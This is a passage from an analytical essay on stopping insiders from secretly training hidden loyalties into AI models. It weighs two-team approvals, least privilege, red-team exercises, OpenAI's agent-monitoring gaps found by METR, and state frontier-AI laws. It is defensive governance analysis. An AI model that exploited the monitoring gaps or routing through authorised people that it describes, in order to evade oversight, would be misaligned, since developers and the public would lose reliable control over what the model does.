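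To require a second conspirator on this route, the company would have to apply the rule earlier, so that any change to the data mix, the graders or the settings of the final training job needed approval from someone on another team who could read the change. The minimum set for this route would then be {engineer, reviewer}, provided that an honest reviewer would recognise what the change was for. But reviewers can miss the purpose of a change. By xAI's account, its reviewers approved the February 2025 change to Grok's prompt because they didn't notice the line that protected Musk.

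Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend dividing development among different teams and having several people review all the code used in it. They would also keep separate human teams in control of different stages even after AI could do all the work, which would stop one executive from running the whole process through AI agents.

These rules slow work down. Banerjee and Aarne say that many of their proposed measures impose "significant productivity taxes", and Davidson and colleagues point out that technical staff routinely fine-tune models in their research. If a company required two signatures for every experiment, people would soon sign without reading. It would be more practical to require them only for changes that could reach a release candidate or a model that writes or grades training material.

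### Approvers who share a boss

Suppose instead that both teams report to the chief technology officer, who is the plotter. The officer can tell both approvers that testing is complete and that the launch can't wait. If one of them refuses, the officer can reassign the approval to someone more willing to give it. The model then gets both approvals, even though only the officer knows about the hidden loyalty.

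Whether two approvers count as two separate obstacles depends on who is plotting. An engineer with no authority over either approver faces two, but an executive who manages both may face only one, since the executive can put pressure on each and control what each is told. An auditor can check for this weakness by tracing both approvers' reporting lines upwards until they meet. Anyone at or above that point may be able to obtain both signatures.

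In most companies, every employee ultimately reports to the chief executive, so no employee is fully independent of that person. An approver whom the chief executive can't dismiss would have to come from the board or from outside the company. Embedded assessors could take this role if a company gave them the power to approve or refuse as well as the right to publish.

Two approvers who report to the same boss are still better than one. They may discuss an odd instruction with each other. If either resigned instead of signing, colleagues would want to know why, and the plotter runs that risk with each approver. But a company that relies on the rule to stop its own executives shouldn't treat two such approvers as independent.

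### Limits on executive override

Davidson and colleagues consider senior executives the most serious threat, because they may already have the permissions needed to insert a hidden loyalty or be able to demand them. They conclude that security has to withstand even the most senior insiders.

Two established computer security principles would help. Under least privilege, each account has only the permissions its owner's job requires. Under zero trust, the system checks every request, regardless of the requester's position or whether they are already inside the network. Kwon and colleagues want developers to adopt zero-trust rules for access to the training pipeline, including for executives.

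A chief executive rarely needs to edit training data or weights, and can decide to release a model without being able to carry out the release. Removing the executive's permission to do these things should therefore barely disrupt the company's work. The executive would then need someone else to do them, and that person might ask questions or refuse.

That person might also believe a false explanation, as the staff in Kastner's fictional scenario do, and then there would still be only one knowing participant. The executive might also be able to give the order to an AI agent. Least privilege would do little good if an executive who lacked permission to change the data could direct an agent that had it, so an agent should have no more access than the person instructing it.

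Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but they argue that some, such as government oversight, can't be removed by the leader alone. Others will be harder to remove if they are efficient and people understand why they exist. They also think that some leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, so safeguards could keep them from considering it at all. The point about outside oversight is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on the leader's state of mind or on employees resisting the leader.

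An auditor should ask what happens when an executive switches off a control. Ideally the exception would expire automatically, the system would record who requested it and why, and the board would hear about it immediately. If an executive can suspend the two-team rule without anyone else finding out, the smallest conspiracy goes back to one person while the suspension lasts.

A company could test this with an authorised exercise. Davidson and colleagues propose that a designated red team try to get past the company's combined defences, including its security and its alignment audits. Banerjee and Aarne suggest using separate test systems for the parts that involve training, to avoid damaging a real model. They also suggest giving the red team extensive access at first and reducing it in later rounds, to find the minimum protection at which defenders reliably win. If the red team also recorded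 how many people's permissions it needed, the company would have its own measured version of the table.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which METR found several new vulnerabilities in how OpenAI monitored its AI agents up to July. At that time, only about 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the patches.

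OpenAI had already announced wider monitoring in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes of an alert. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

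However, the monitors check for misbehaviour by AI agents, such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If an engineer who has permission to change a dataset tells an agent to change it, the monitors may not flag it. To catch a human plotter, the company would also have to examine what people ask the agents to do.

Two other measures are more relevant to hidden loyalties. OpenAI has reduced standing privileges in its research systems. This should leave fewer people able to act alone, but OpenAI gives no numbers and doesn't say whether executives lost any access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, says a model must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally, and therefore before it can help train its successors.

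The overview also mentions encrypting checkpoints, which mainly protects them from theft. Neither announcement describes a check that the deployed model is the one evaluators tested, or a tamper-proof record of training data. OpenAI may have both, but an outsider can't place the company above Davidson's lowest level on this evidence.

### Whether state laws cover training

Laws in three American states require large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. DLA Piper (2026) describes the laws as very similar, except that only Illinois requires audits.

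Most relevantly, the framework in Illinois must describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). "Unreleased" probably means that the public can't download the weights, in which case the duty also covers models that customers use through the company's own service. The California and New York laws are so similar that their frameworks presumably have to address weights too.

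This duty covers replacement better than it covers training. Someone who replaces an approved model without permission has clearly made an unauthorised modification, but on a narrow reading, an engineer who is allowed to train the model and secretly gives it a loyalty may not have made one. The duty also refers only to the weights, not to the data or graders that shape them.

The laws target the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. A loyalty that helped someone take over a military system might qualify, but one that steered customers to a particular supplier almost certainly wouldn't. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* adds that only state attorneys general can enforce these laws, so a cheated customer couldn't use them to sue. Latham & Watkins note that all three laws also exclude risks from lawful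 activity by the federal government. This exclusion might exempt a loyalty that served a federal agency.

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check compliance with the law's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This is different from testing a model for hidden goals, so how closely auditors look at training will depend partly on what developers write in their frameworks. An auditor can ask to see the approvals if a developer has committed to having two teams approve every change to the training data, but will have much less to check if the developer has committed only to "appropriate access controls".

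Illinois also makes it harder for an executive to drop a safeguard quietly. A developer must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification. An executive who formally abolished a two-team rule would have to explain this in public if the rule was in the framework and the change counted as material. An executive who secretly ignored the rule would publish nothing, and employees might be the only people who knew.

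Those employees will have somewhere to report it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates for the person who reported and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. If one of the officers is the plotter, they could learn of the report from those summaries. Covered employees can also use a hotline run by the state attorney general, and executives can't read the reports made to it or shut it down. California also protects whistleblowers, but New York's law does not.

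Banerjee and Aarne propose voluntary federal standards that would cover the missing parts of training, including the origin of data, approval by several people and monitoring for insider threats. The basic level would protect against criminal groups and disgruntled employees, and the higher levels against increasingly well-funded states. These levels are based mostly on an attacker's budget and manpower, so they are a poor fit for the threat from a chief executive. Someone who can order a control switched off needs neither money nor staff to get past it. A standard meant to stop executives would also have to specify who can overrule them.
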